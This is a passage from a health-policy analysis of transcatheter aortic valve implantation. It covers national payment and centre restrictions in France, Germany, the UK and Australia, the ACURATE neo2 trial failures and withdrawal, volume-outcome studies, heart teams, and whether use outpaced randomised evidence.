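France restricted TAVI to a limited set of hospitals and required them to report their patients. Sixteen centres were performing it in 2009 and 33 in 2010. FRANCE 2, which followed an earlier registry called FRANCE, enrolled every TAVI patient at all 33 centres and at one in Monaco from January 2010 to January 2012. According to *High Post-Procedural Transvalvular Gradient or Delayed Mean Gradient Increase*, a study based on FRANCE 2, a heart team had judged each of these patients unsuitable for surgery. France was therefore collecting complete national data almost two years before the FDA approved its first TAVI valve.

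The French Society of Cardiology started the next registry, France-TAVI, in 2013. It covered 48 of the 50 active centres, according to *Long-Term Prognosis Value of Paravalvular Leak and Patient–Prosthesis Mismatch*.

In December 2009, France also introduced a national tariff, a fixed payment to the hospital for each TAVI. The number of procedures rose from 320 in 2009 to 1,523 in 2010. The number of centres doubled, but this explains only part of the rise, because the average centre also went from 20 procedures a year to 46.

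TAVI use in France grew quickly even though the country restricted which centres could perform it. *Transcatheter and surgical aortic valve replacement for aortic stenosis in France* (Havet, Testud and colleagues, 2026) uses national health insurance records to follow every authorised hospital from 2010 to 2022. Over that period, TAVI grew from 10% of aortic valve replacements to 67%, and reached 16,770 procedures a year.

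### Germany: early payment and late rules

Germany let hospitals start TAVI before it set binding requirements. *The transcatheter aortic valve implementation (TAVI)* (Merkel, Eikermann and colleagues, 2015) reports 10 centres in 2007, 80 in 2010 and 93 in 2013. Professional societies recommended that every TAVI hospital have its own heart surgery department, but 14 centres in 2010 and 17 in 2013 had none. In January 2015 the Federal Joint Committee, which decides what German public health insurance covers, required TAVI hospitals to have both a cardiology and a heart surgery department.

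TAVI was routine in Germany by 2014. Mylotte, Piazza and Serruys report in *TAVI adoption in Germany* that German hospitals performed 13,264 procedures that year, or 164 per million people, compared with 23 per million in Ireland. TAVI had overtaken surgery in Germany a year earlier for patients who needed only a new aortic valve.

The usual explanation for this growth is that Germany paid hospitals well and early, but sources disagree on how early. Mylotte and Osnabrugge's European study dates the German tariff to January 2008, whereas Merkel's paper and the commentary on Germany date it to 2010. Both dates could be right if the first tariff covered only part of the cost. If full payment came only in 2010, it cannot have started the growth, because procedures had already nearly tripled in 2009.

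Merkel and colleagues also interviewed nine cardiologists and one surgeon, who described competition between hospitals and a wish to be seen as innovative. Doctors at smaller hospitals did not accept that they needed an on-site surgical department, and hospitals without one hired an outside surgeon for TAVI. Ten people cannot represent a country, but their accounts suggest that some hospitals did not follow the voluntary recommendations because they could lose patients to competitors if they waited.

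The 2015 rule requiring a surgical department changed the number of centres only slightly. *The current state of TAVI in Germany*, a survey from 2023–2024, counted 85 centres, eight fewer than in 2013. Use per million people nearly doubled after the rule took effect, so it did not stop growth.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK relied more on guidance and local budgets. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advised the health service on which patients were suitable, and the bodies that buy NHS care limited how many procedures they would fund. In 2011 TAVI had no national tariff, and local health trusts had to find the money.

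The UK also recorded every case. *UK TAVI registry* (Ludman, 2019) reports 3,250 procedures in 2016, or 49.5 per million people, and an in-hospital death rate of 1.8%. Germany had already reached more than three times as many procedures per million people two years earlier. The UK therefore monitored TAVI well, but in a fairly small number of patients, and its data don't cover the patients who went without it.

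France and the UK have similar populations, and each had 33 centres in 2011. In 2009 the UK performed 561 procedures and France 320, but in 2011 France performed 2,447 and the UK 1,037. The French tariff of December 2009 could explain much of the 2011 gap, which the number of centres cannot explain.

Australia's approach was closest to the American one. Its public insurer, also called Medicare, tied payment for TAVI to accreditation and to a heart team's assessment of the patient. Like CMS, it could use its budget to control where TAVI took place as well as how much was done, while British funding limits mainly controlled the amount.

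### How far payment and wealth explain the gap

Mylotte and colleagues studied 11 countries, asking a leading doctor in each for the national registry figures from 2007 to 2011. They checked the answers against a market research firm's estimates, then compared each country's use of TAVI with its wealth, health spending and method of payment.

Germany had the highest rate in 2011, at 88.7 procedures per million people, and Portugal the lowest, at 6.1. More recent rates come from two datasets of the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), *Interventional cardiology procedures* and *Interventional cardiology infrastructure*. The recent figures in the table are for 2023 or 2024, except the Irish rate of use, which is for 2017.

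| Country | Who paid in 2011 | TAVI per million, 2011 | TAVI per million, recent | Hospitals per million, 2011 | Hospitals per million, recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | National tariff | 89 | 312 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Switzerland | National tariff | 64 | 256 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Denmark | National tariff | 43 | 218 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| France | National tariff | 38 | 307 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Italy | Varied by region | 31 | 223 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
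| Belgium | Hospital | 26 | 127 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Netherlands | Hospital | 26 | 170 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Spain | Hospital | 17 | 148 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| United Kingdom | Local trust | 17 | 140 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Ireland | Hospital | 6 | 37 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Portugal | Surgical tariff, hospital paid the rest | 6 | 185 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Use of TAVI was strongly associated with how it was paid for. In the four countries with a national TAVI tariff, doctors performed an average of 698 procedures per million people aged 75 or over, compared with 213 in the six where hospitals or local trusts paid some or all of the cost. Use was also strongly correlated with health spending per person (0.80, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). The correlation with national income per person was weaker, at 0.53, and could be due to chance in so small a group of countries.

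The effect of payment rules is hard to separate from the effect of health spending, because countries with a tariff also tended to spend more on health. But some countries with different payment rules spent similar amounts. Switzerland and the Netherlands each spent a little over $5,000 per person, yet Switzerland, which had a tariff, performed about twice as many procedures relative to its older population. France and Belgium both spent about $3,970 per person, and France, which had a tariff, performed about 40% more procedures by the same measure. These comparisons suggest that payment rules had a separate effect, though two pairs of countries are limited evidence.

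Countries with more TAVI hospitals did not always treat more patients. Belgium had the most centres per person in 2011, but each performed an average of 13 procedures. Denmark performed more procedures per person than Belgium at three centres, which averaged 80 each. Today France treats almost as many people per million as Germany, in fewer hospitals. A country can therefore concentrate TAVI in a few hospitals without treating fewer patients, as long as it pays for enough procedures and patients can reach them.

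The CE mark cannot explain the differences within Europe, because the same valves were on sale in all 11 countries. Wealth matters more when a wider range of countries is compared. The ESC reports a TAVI rate of 190 per million people in its high-income member countries and 8 per million in its middle-income ones. Approval of a valve may make little difference to patients in the poorer countries if nobody can pay for it.

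Havet and colleagues found no significant jump or acceleration in TAVI's monthly share of French valve replacements after the PARTNER 2A and PARTNER 3 trials or the European guideline updates of 2017 and 2021. French doctors may have anticipated the results, or responded too gradually for the analysis to detect. Either way, the pattern is hard to reconcile with doctors waiting for each trial before moving to the next group of patients.

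These comparisons cannot prove that a tariff caused the higher use. A government may introduce a tariff because its doctors are already keen on TAVI, and 11 countries are too few to allow for every other difference. The raw rates also exaggerate some gaps because some countries have older populations. Germany performed 14 times as many procedures per million people as Ireland in 2011, but only about eight times as many per million people aged 75 or over. National averages also hide differences within countries, including unequal access in England.

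The early counts are uncertain. Published totals for Germany in 2008 are 637, 921 and 1,463. The totals agree much better for later years, so the broad ranking of countries is probably right, but growth rates from the first years are unreliable.

A high rate of use is not necessarily good, either. Mylotte and colleagues estimated that only 17.9% of suitable patients in the 11 countries had received TAVI by 2011, and concluded that doctors were using it too little. Their estimate assumed that severe stenosis was equally common among older people everywhere, and they thanked a Medtronic employee for helping develop the project. By 2014, the same method put German use at 109% of the eligible population. Either German doctors were treating many patients outside the original group, or the estimate of that group was too small. The commentary on Germany favours the first explanation, and the patients'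 falling risk scores support it. These figures don't show which country's patients lived longest.

### ACURATE neo2: sold first, randomised later

Sapien and CoreValve did well in randomised trials after Europe had approved them. Boston Scientific's ACURATE valves were also approved in Europe before their randomised trials, but did badly in them. The first widely used version, the self-expanding ACURATE neo, was approved in Europe in 2014, according to Healio's *Acurate neo fails to meet noninferiority in head-to-head trial* (2020).

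Two randomised trials of that version began in 2017. ACURATE neo failed the test for non-inferiority in both, but the ACURATE line stayed on the market. In SCOPE I, 24% of ACURATE neo patients had a composite endpoint event within 30 days, compared with 16% of Sapien 3 patients. DAIC (2020) reported that in SCOPE II, fewer patients needed a pacemaker with ACURATE neo than with Medtronic's CoreValve Evolut (10.5% against 18%), but more died of cardiac causes within a year (8.4% against 3.9%).

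Its successor, ACURATE neo2, was on sale in more than 50 countries before anyone had tested it in a randomised trial. That trial, ACURATE IDE, took place in the United States and Canada, where the valve was not yet approved. *ACURATE neo2 valve versus commercially available transcatheter heart valves*, by Makkar, Ramana and colleagues, reports that 71 centres randomised 1,500 patients between June 2019 and April 2023, assigning half to ACURATE neo2 and half to a Sapien 3 or Evolut valve. The main outcome was death, stroke or rehospitalisation within a year, with a non-inferiority margin of eight percentage points.

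The investigators used a Bayesian analysis, which gives the probability that the true difference lies in a given range. They estimated event rates of 16.2% with ACURATE neo2 and 9.5% with the other valves. The difference of 6.6 points was inside the margin, but its interval ran from 3.0 to 10.2 points. According to Boston Scientific's *ACURATE neo2™ Aortic Valve System data presented at late-breaking clinical trial session* (2024), the probability that the valve was non-inferior was 77.9%, below the 97.5% the trial required.

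Unlike SCOPE II, which left the answer uncertain, the trial gave strong evidence that ACURATE neo2 was worse than its competitors, because the whole interval lay above zero. The table shows the rates from the trial's conventional analysis, which differ slightly from the Bayesian estimates. The figures for death from any cause, stroke and rehospitalisation come from a summary by SCAI.

| Outcome at one year | ACURATE neo2 | Sapien 3 or Evolut |
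|---|---|---|
| Death, stroke or rehospitalisation | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| Death from any cause | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Death from cardiovascular causes | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Stroke | 5.7% | 3.4% |
| Rehospitalisation | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Heart attack | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Moderate leak | 4.4% | 1.8% |

The difference in deaths from any cause could be due to chance, but the differences in stroke, heart attack and cardiovascular death were statistically significant.

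Boston Scientific attributed the higher event rate to frames that had not opened fully. About a fifth of the ACURATE neo2 valves were under-expanded, and 18.8% of patients with those valves had one of the main events, compared with 12.4% of the other ACURATE neo2 patients. In November 2024 the company warned doctors of the problem and revised its instructions and training. But under-expansion can be only part of the explanation, because 12.4% is still higher than the comparison group's 9.1%. Heavy calcium may also have kept some frames from opening fully and independently made those patients more likely to fall ill.

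By contrast, an analysis of Sweden's national registry presented in March 2025 found no difference between ACURATE neo2 and the Sapien 3 and Evolut valves in deaths, strokes or admissions for heart failure, according to Cardiovascular News' *Acurate neo2 shows “reassuring” performance in observational study after stuttering IDE trial* (2025). Swedish operators may have had more practice with the valve than the Americans, who were new to it, and may have avoided using it in the patients it suited least. Randomisation rules out such selection, so the trial is the better guide to how the valves compare, but it doesn't show whether experienced operators would have done better.

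On 28 May 2025 Boston Scientific stopped selling ACURATE neo2 and its newer version, ACURATE Prime, worldwide. Its letter to French hospitals, *Urgent : Informations importantes sur un produit* (2025), told doctors to stop implanting the valves. Regulators had added a formal condition to the CE certificate, and the company would have had to run a new randomised trial and set up registries to stay on the market. Boston Scientific called the cost prohibitive but maintained that the valve worked when doctors followed the revised instructions. An analyst quoted by MedTech Dive wrote that the company had told investors its path to American approval was unclear and that Europe's requirements would be greater still.

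European regulators asked for the kind of trial they had not required before sale only after a trial in North America had found a problem. By then, more than 80,000 people had received the valve, according to the conference website CRTonline. If the trial's difference of 5.7 percentage points applied to all of them, about 4,600 people died, had a stroke or were readmitted within a year who would not have with another valve. The Swedish results suggest the true number could be much lower.

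The harm to these patients was avoidable in a way that the early deaths with Sapien and CoreValve were not. In 2007 an inoperable patient who refused an unproven valve had no good alternative. By the time ACURATE neo2 arrived, a similar patient could have had a Sapien or Evolut valve, both already tested in randomised trials, so there was much less to gain from allowing another valve onto the market before a trial.

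## Did restricting TAVI to heart teams and experienced centres help patients?

Medicare, France and Germany limited which hospitals could offer TAVI, though by different rules. Such limits rest on three claims: that operators improve with practice, that busy centres have better results, and that a surgeon and a cardiologist deciding together choose the right treatment more often than one doctor alone. Any of these could be true without the others.

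### Learning curves

A learning curve is the improvement that comes as an operator or hospital does more procedures in total. Volume is the number done each year. The two are easy to confuse because new programmes are usually small, but a cardiologist who has done 500 TAVIs and now does ten a year has a low volume and is not a beginner.

The early Vancouver series was consistent with a learning curve but was too small to rule out chance. Later studies of single hospitals have the same problem. *Avoiding the Learning Curve for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* compares the first 50 patients of a programme that opened in 2015 with 219 patients at a more established one. At the death rates of the time, one or two of those 50 patients would be expected to die within a month, too few for a useful comparison. The investigators therefore also compared procedure time and the amount of contrast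 dye used, which they could measure in every patient.

*Procedural Volume and Outcomes for Transcatheter Aortic-Valve Replacement* (Vemulapalli, Carroll and colleagues, 2019) examined 113,662 procedures at 555 American hospitals from 2015 to 2017, using the TVT Registry, a national registry with enough deaths to study. Hospitals that did fewer procedures had higher death rates. NEJM Journal Watch pointed out that earlier studies with this result had used first-generation equipment and might have included new centres that were still learning. To test for a learning effect, Vemulapalli and colleagues excluded each hospital's first 12 months and found almost the same gap.

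Low-volume hospitals continued to have worse results after their first year, so beginners' mistakes explain little of the difference between them and high-volume hospitals in those years. New operators may still have had a learning curve.

### Busy hospitals and busy operators

The main analysis by Vemulapalli and colleagues covered the 96,256 procedures done through the groin. After adjusting for differences between patients, they compared the quarter of hospitals with the lowest volumes, averaging 27 procedures a year, with the quarter with the highest, averaging 143. Individual operators showed a similar pattern. According to Cardiovascular Business, adjusted mortality differed by about 24% in relative terms between operators doing 11 and 70 procedures a year.

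*Contemporary Operator Procedural Volumes and Outcomes for TAVR and MTEER* (Kumbhani, Girotra and colleagues, 2026) examined operators again in the same registry, using 358,943 TAVI procedures from 2020 to 2023. It compared operators who did fewer than 15 a year with those who did more than 37. Two doctors performed each procedure, so the study assigned it to the one with more lifetime experience. Assigning it to the less experienced one gave similar results.

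The number needed to harm in the table is how many patients the less practised hospital or operator must treat for one more of them to have the bad outcome. For hospitals, it is calculated from the adjusted death rates.

| Comparison | Outcome | Low volume | High volume | Adjusted odds ratio | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals (Vemulapalli and colleagues) | Death within 30 days | 3.19% | 2.66% | 1.21 | 189 |
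| Hospitals, without their first 12 months | Death within 30 days | 3.10% | 2.61% | 1.19 | 204 |
| Operators (Kumbhani and colleagues) | Death within 30 days | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.13 | 250 |
| Operators | Death, stroke or another major complication within 30 days | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.10 | 200 |
| Operators | Complication in hospital | 7.1% | 6.4% | 1.09 | 143 |

The estimate of one extra death per 250 patients probably overstates the operator effect. It comes from death rates of 2.4% and 2.0%, which seem not to be fully adjusted, because they correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.2 and the adjusted ratio is 1.13. Applying the adjusted ratio to a death rate of 2.0% gives about 2.25%, or one extra death for roughly every 390 patients. The ratio's confidence interval, 1.02 to 1.26, gives a range from one extra death per 200 patients to one per 2,600.

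The gap in outcomes between high-volume and low-volume hospitals seems to have narrowed. *The Relation between Volume and Outcome of Transcatheter and Surgical Aortic Valve*, a meta-analysis of six studies with patients treated between 2005 and 2016, found that the odds of death at high-volume hospitals were less than half those at low-volume ones. In the most recent hospital study, of 487,159 patients, low-volume sites had 1.12 times the odds of death within 30 days and 1.19 times the odds of a major complication (American College of Cardiology's *Higher TAVR Volume Associated With Lower Complications, Not Lower Failure to Rescue* (2026)). The meta-analysis may overstate the earlier gap, because it excluded studies that had not used a specific volume cut-off, and most of those it included relied on administrative records. But it is plausible that the gap narrowed, since the equipment became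 easier to use and the patients were healthier.

That study also tested one explanation for the gap. Mauler-Wittwer and Noble (2022), in *Volume-Outcome Relationship in Surgical and Cardiac Transcatheter Interventions*, argued that busy centres are better at rescuing patients when something goes wrong. If so, patients who have a major complication should be more likely to survive it at a busy hospital. In the 2026 study they were not, so busy hospitals seem to do better mainly because they have fewer complications.

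The operator data fit that explanation. Low-volume operators took longer, used more contrast dye and left more leakage around the valve. Their results were worse at both large and small hospitals, and many of them worked at fairly busy ones. The median volume of the hospitals where their patients had TAVI was 113 procedures a year. A minimum volume for hospitals therefore doesn't exclude an operator who does ten cases a year at a hospital that does 200.

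### Why the association could mislead

Neither registry study randomised patients. The registry was compulsory, which Sensible Medicine's *The tension between expertise and convenience in complex medical care* stresses as an advantage. But hospitals reported their own outcomes, and Kumbhani and colleagues could not adjust for frailty or social circumstances. If small hospitals treated frailer patients, some of their excess deaths were due to frailty rather than a lack of skill.

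Differences in patients could also hide a real effect. Low-volume operators did more low-risk cases and fewer difficult ones, such as those needing a route other than the groin. If the adjustment didn't fully account for this, low volume is more harmful than it appears.

Low-risk patients, however, were less likely to die within 30 days if a low-volume operator treated them. Kumbhani and colleagues suggest this may be due to chance, which is reasonable given how many comparisons they made. The finding still weakens the case for strict volume minimums for operators treating low-risk patients.

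Reverse causation is a separate problem, since doctors may send more patients to a hospital because it already has good results. If so, closing a small hospital with poor results would still help the patients who went elsewhere, but a rule that pushed it to treat more people would not improve its care.

These studies may also understate what the restrictions achieved. Every hospital in them worked under Medicare's rules, and Kumbhani and colleagues left out those that did fewer than 20 procedures in four years. The results therefore cannot show how patients would have fared if any hospital with a catheter laboratory had been free to start in 2012, when the equipment was cruder and the patients much sicker.

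### No natural threshold

Even if volume does improve results, the data don't show a clear minimum volume. ACC, SCAI and STS wrote in their July 2026 letter to CMS that the relation is continuous, with no clear point at which an operator becomes competent.

Suppose the death rate falls by the same amount each time a hospital's volume doubles. Going from 27 to 143 procedures takes about 2.4 doublings and lowers the death rate by 0.53 percentage points, so each doubling saves about two lives per 1,000 patients, whether the hospital goes from 20 to 40 procedures or from 70 to 140. Under this assumption, a higher minimum is always safer. The only reason to stop raising it is that patients have to travel further or wait longer, so whoever sets the minimum must decide how much extra travel and waiting to accept to prevent one death.

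Medicare's minimum of 20 TAVIs a year was too low to exclude most of the hospitals with worse results. The quarter of hospitals that performed the fewest TAVIs averaged 27 a year.

CMS's June 2026 proposal included a minimum of 15 procedures a year for operators. Kumbhani and colleagues used the same figure to separate the lowest-volume third of operators from the rest. They chose it to make three groups of equal size, so about a third of operators necessarily fell below it. Their results do not change abruptly at 15. The societies objected that a minimum at that level could reduce access in regions with otherwise well-established programmes.

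### Heart teams

The American registry and the big randomised trials are little help in judging whether joint decisions benefited patients. From 2012 Medicare required a heart team for every TAVI it paid for, so the registry has almost no patients treated without one for comparison. In the trials, investigators assigned patients to different treatments, not to different ways of choosing one.

The case therefore relies heavily on expert consensus. The three societies told CMS that the heart team had been "central to appropriate patient selection and optimal outcomes", but cited no study for this. Guidelines and consensus documents supported their request that nurses and coordinators be required on the team.

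Some indirect evidence suggests that clinical judgement adds useful information to a risk score. In the first PARTNER trials, surgeons took account of problems that the STS score missed. This supports having an experienced surgeon examine the patient, but it does not prove that two specialists choose better than one.

A stronger argument for heart teams is that they make patients less dependent on one doctor's bias. A cardiologist who performs TAVI and a surgeon who replaces valves each have a professional and often a financial reason to prefer their own procedure, and the patient hears from both. This matters most when the choice is close, as it is for a fairly young patient with a bicuspid valve, and much less for an 88-year-old whom no surgeon would operate on. But both doctors usually work for the same hospital, so a heart team gives little protection against treating someone who would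 be better off with no procedure.

A joint decision also need not take much longer. The societies proposed that one specialist examine the patient in person while the other contributes separately, for instance by telehealth. An elderly patient would then get both opinions without having to travel twice.

Joint operating is a separate and more expensive requirement, because it occupies two senior doctors for each procedure. Kumbhani and colleagues wrote that it enhances safety, but all their patients were treated under the two-operator rule, so their data can't be used to test this. SCAI's *Proposed TAVR NCD Released* reports that the June 2026 proposal would let one operator work alone. If the final rule does too, hospitals will probably switch at different times, and researchers could compare results before and after.

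### Waiting, distance and unequal access

Patients can have experienced centres and still go without treatment, as in England. *Geographical Inequality in Access to Aortic Valve Intervention in England* analysed every TAVI in the national registry from April 2019 to March 2023. In the final year, 36 hospitals performed 7,697 procedures, or about 214 each, far more than the average for the busiest quarter of American hospitals in 2015–2017. Yet the national rate, 136 per million people, was below the western European average for 2019.

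The investigators grouped patients by where they lived, using the areas of the clinical commissioning groups that bought local health care. In 2022/23 the highest rate of TAVI was more than 15 times the lowest, and ten areas had rates below 50 procedures per million. A few extreme areas can exaggerate the ratio of highest to lowest, but differences also grew among the middle half of areas as TAVI became more common overall. Their rates ranged from 66 to 115 per million three years earlier and from 76 to 159 in 2022/23.

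Areas with little TAVI did not make up for it with more surgery. The correlation between an area's TAVI rate and its surgery rate was 0.06. The investigators could not adjust for age differences between local populations, which would explain some of the variation, but they doubted that these could explain so much.

They also cite an estimate that long waiting lists for TAVI lead to more than 500 avoidable deaths a year in the UK. By comparison, if the difference Vemulapalli and colleagues found applied in England, treating every TAVI patient at a hospital like those in the highest American quarter by volume, rather than the lowest, would have prevented about 41 deaths in 2022/23. Even if the waiting-list estimate is several times too high, delay did more harm than a general shift to low-volume hospitals would have done.

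We can make the same comparison for one patient. The English investigators cite a death rate of 50% within two years for people with untreated, symptomatic severe stenosis, which is a little under 3% a month if the risk is steady. At that rate, about six extra days of waiting would cancel the benefit of a busier hospital, which is a 0.53 percentage point lower risk of death in the first 30 days. People on a waiting list may be healthier than the patients in that estimate, but even at a third of the risk, the benefit would be gone in under three weeks. This calculation counts only deaths, and only the hospital's advantage in the first 30 days, so it leaves out any lasting harm from a badly placed valve.

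Restricting TAVI to a few hospitals accounts for only part of England's delay. British health bodies also limited how many procedures they would fund, and France reached more than twice the UK's rate while still restricting TAVI to authorised centres. Limiting the number of centres harms patients when those centres aren't given the capacity to treat everyone referred to them. The English investigators asked for more capacity at existing centres first, and suggested considering new centres without heart surgery in some areas.

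Opening more centres also doesn't guarantee better access. The number of American hospitals performing TAVI rose by 49% between 2017 and 2023, but Kumbhani and colleagues note that more than 90% of the growth in TAVI and a similar mitral valve procedure was outside rural areas. Many of the new programmes probably shared patients who could already reach a hospital offering TAVI. That lowers each operator's volume and does little for patients who live three hours from the nearest one.

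The English study compares areas and does not break down its results by income or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether poorer patients or ethnic minorities lose most from these limits. In an American study of 166,248 TAVI patients, 4.2% were Black, a smaller share than in the older population. Limiting which hospitals can perform TAVI may contribute to that gap, but so could missed diagnoses, doctors referring fewer Black patients, or a real difference in how common the disease is.

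### Measuring results instead of counting procedures

The number of procedures a hospital performs is only an indirect measure of its quality, and some low-volume hospitals do well. Vemulapalli and colleagues found that death rates varied more among low-volume hospitals than among high-volume ones, so a minimum volume requirement excludes good programmes along with bad ones. An insurer that has audited data on every patient could judge hospitals by their results instead.

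In June 2026 CMS proposed changes to its coverage rules. The American College of Cardiology's *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026) described them as a shift from fixed volume thresholds to oversight of outcomes and quality. The Heart Valve Disease Policy Task Force (2026), a group of 30 that includes clinicians and patient advocates, strongly supported dropping the hospital minimums. In January the professional societies had asked for both outcome measures and minimum volumes, in a letter published by the Society of Thoracic Surgeons (2026).

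Nelson and colleagues used registry data to simulate the two approaches. They used hospitals' results from 2017 to 2020 to decide where later patients should have gone, then estimated how those patients would have done. Choosing hospitals by results produced better national outcomes than sending patients to the nearest hospital with at least 50 procedures a year, but it reduced geographic access, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Composite Outcome Thresholds Associated With Improved TAVI Outcomes, Less Geographic Access* (2023). The American College of Cardiology's *Volume vs. Outcome Thresholds for TAVI* (2023) reports that the findings did not differ by race. The simulation assumes that patients who switch hospitals would do as well as the receiving hospital's own patients, which may be optimistic if that hospital suddenly had many more patients.

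The main objection to relying on results is that even several years of figures from a small hospital cover too few patients. Suppose 2% of TAVI patients nationally die within 30 days, and an inspector wants to find hospitals where the true risk is 4%. The inspector looks at three years of results and investigates a hospital if an average one would have less than a 5% chance of at least as many deaths.

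| TAVIs a year | Patients in three years | Deaths expected at 2% risk | Deaths expected at 4% risk | Deaths that trigger an investigation | Chance of investigating an average hospital | Chance of investigating a hospital with 4% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4 | 3% | 22% |
| 50 | 150 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 3% | 39% |
| 200 | 600 | 12 | 24 | 19 | 4% | 88% |

A hospital that treats 20 patients a year and doubles their risk of death would escape investigation nearly four times out of five, even after three years. The inspector would usually detect the problem if the hospital treated 200 patients a year.

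The inspector can't detect smaller differences from a single hospital's results. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a death rate of 2.4% from one of 2.0%, the inspector would need about 8,000 patients, or 40 years of results from a hospital treating 200 a year. Researchers could detect a gap of that size between high- and low-volume operators only by pooling data from hundreds of hospitals. An insurer can therefore learn something from a small hospital's volume that it can't learn from the hospital's own death count.

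An inspector can detect a bad programme sooner by counting complications in hospital, which are about three times as frequent as deaths. However, hospitals have more room for judgement in reporting complications. Collecting data over a longer period also helps, but more patients are then treated by a bad programme before anyone acts.

Kolkailah, Navar and colleagues (2026) raised the concern that ranking centres on outcomes, even after risk adjustment, could make operators less willing to offer TAVI to high-risk patients. Those patients can have the most to gain, as the inoperable patients in PARTNER 1B did. The pressure would be greatest at small hospitals, because one extra death at a hospital that treats 20 patients a year raises its annual death rate by five percentage points.

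## Did use spread ahead of the evidence?

By the end of 2011, doctors had implanted about 40,000 valves by catheter, nearly all of them in Europe. The only large randomised evidence came from the first PARTNER trial, which enrolled inoperable and high-risk patients. Three researchers at the Belgian Health Care Knowledge Centre, which advises the Belgian government, concluded that many of these procedures had no medical or economic justification.

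### The Belgian critique and the replies

Van Brabandt, Neyt and Hulstaert (2012), in *Transcatheter aortic valve implantation (TAVI)*, argued in the BMJ, a British medical journal, that use had spread ahead of the evidence. CardioExchange's *TAVI* (2012) noted that none of their concerns was new, but they had combined points that critics had previously made separately.

Critics objected to the CE mark, which they said put a heart valve "on the same footing as domestic appliances such as toasters". They wanted regulators to approve a high-risk device only for specific groups of patients, each backed by good randomised trials, and suggested that insurers might pay for the device only in those groups.

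For patients who could have surgery, they thought TAVI was hard to justify at its price. In PARTNER 1A, strokes and brief stroke-like episodes were roughly twice as common with TAVI as with surgery. In Belgium the first hospital stay cost €43,600 on average with TAVI and €23,700 with surgery, and the valve alone cost €18,000.

They accepted that inoperable patients benefited, but advised Belgium to pay for the procedure in only about 10% of the patients then under consideration, those whom surgeons could not operate on for technical reasons such as previous operations or radiation to the chest. The centre's full assessment, *Transcatheter aortic valve implantation (TAVI)* by Neyt, Van Brabandt and colleagues, added that such patients are easy to identify. They may also be fairly healthy otherwise, whereas someone refused surgery because of failing lungs may soon die of lung disease.

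The most serious accusation concerned the 90 inoperable patients randomised under PARTNER's "continued access" scheme, among whom more died with TAVI than without it. The figures came out at an FDA meeting in July 2011, but a year later Edwards had still not published them. When the Belgians asked for further data, the FDA told them it belonged to the company, and neither Edwards nor the principal investigator answered their requests.

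Cardiac Interventions Today's *BMJ Publication Questions Safety and Cost-Effectiveness of TAVI* (2012) carried two replies to the BMJ article. Martyn Thomas, a London cardiologist who had received research funding from Edwards, said the FDA had asked for the extra randomisation to avoid distorting the other half of the trial. If inoperable patients had no other way to get a valve, doctors might have been tempted to classify them as operable. He also said the FDA considered the group too small to analyse separately. Edwards called the article a repackaging of old arguments and pointed to more than 350 peer-reviewed publications on its valve.

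Neither reply explains why the results stayed unpublished. A group too small to analyse alone can still be combined with the main trial's data, and doing so reduces TAVI's advantage but leaves it large. The Belgians were therefore right to want the data published, but the data did not overturn the case for treating inoperable patients.

Thomas cited an American analysis in which TAVI was cheaper and better than surgery. Both sides could be right about cost in their own countries, because a shorter hospital stay saves more money where a day in hospital costs more. The objection about stroke was sound in 2012, but the later trials weakened it.

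Thomas also argued that the FDA's caution harmed Americans. He said European doctors would be using 14 French equipment in 2012, a little under 5 millimetres across, while Americans would still have equipment of 7 to 8 millimetres. The larger equipment did damage more arteries.

### The route through the chest

The Belgians worried most about patients whose leg arteries were unsuitable and who received the valve through the tip of the heart. In the British registry, 25% of the 1,620 patients were treated by this route, and about a quarter of them died within a year. In France, 20% of 2,430 patients were, and a fifth of them died within six months. People with diseased leg arteries tend to be sicker, so these death rates do not show that the route was at fault. But no randomised trial had tested the route in inoperable patients. According to Van Brabandt and colleagues, the FDA had proposed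 including such a group in PARTNER and the sponsor had declined.

A small Danish trial, STACCATO, compared this route with surgery in patients who could have either. The safety board stopped the trial after five of 34 TAVI patients had died or had a major stroke or kidney failure within 30 days, compared with one of 36 surgical patients. Thomas objected that the operators were still learning and that the patients were at low surgical risk. With so few events, the difference could also be due to chance.

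British professional societies had called for randomised trials to begin once hospitals were past their learning curve. Waiting would make the trials fairer to TAVI, but the comparison would not include patients treated in the meantime. Leif Thuesen, who presented the STACCATO trial, thought doctors were already using TAVI in patients who did not need it. One man who did not want surgery had gone to Canada for the procedure, and Thuesen remarked that "indications are slipping".

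This part of the critique has held up best, since PARTNER 2A later found no advantage over surgery for patients treated through the chest.

### Lower-risk patients

The gap between use and evidence varies greatly between patient groups. For each group, the table shows an early sign of substantial use and the first sizeable randomised comparison.

| Patients | Sign of substantial use | Randomised evidence |
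|---|---|---|
| Inoperable or high risk | More than 8,700 TAVI patients in 11 European countries by the end of 2009 | 2010 and 2011 |
| Treated through the chest | A fifth to a quarter of French and British TAVI patients by 2011 | 2011 and 2016, with no clear advantage over surgery |
| Low risk | About 30% of low-risk patients in Germany's registry in 2014–2015 | 2019 |
| Under 65 | Almost half of American valve replacements in 2021 | No trial large enough |
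| Bicuspid valve | More than 2,700 American patients in 2015–2018 | 100 patients, in 2024 |

In Germany's national registry, 6,062 of the 20,549 low-risk patients who had only their aortic valve replaced in 2014 and 2015 received TAVI. As in France, doctors evidently did not wait for the first large trials in such patients, which reported four years later.

Low-risk patients are not necessarily young, however, and the Germans who received TAVI were generally older than those who had surgery. In early 2014, Merkel and colleagues interviewed cardiologists and a surgeon, who judged the evidence good for patients aged 75 or over but insufficient for younger ones because nobody knew how long the valves would last. One cardiologist said the patients who asked for TAVI were the ones "to whom one would offer it reluctantly", because they were younger.

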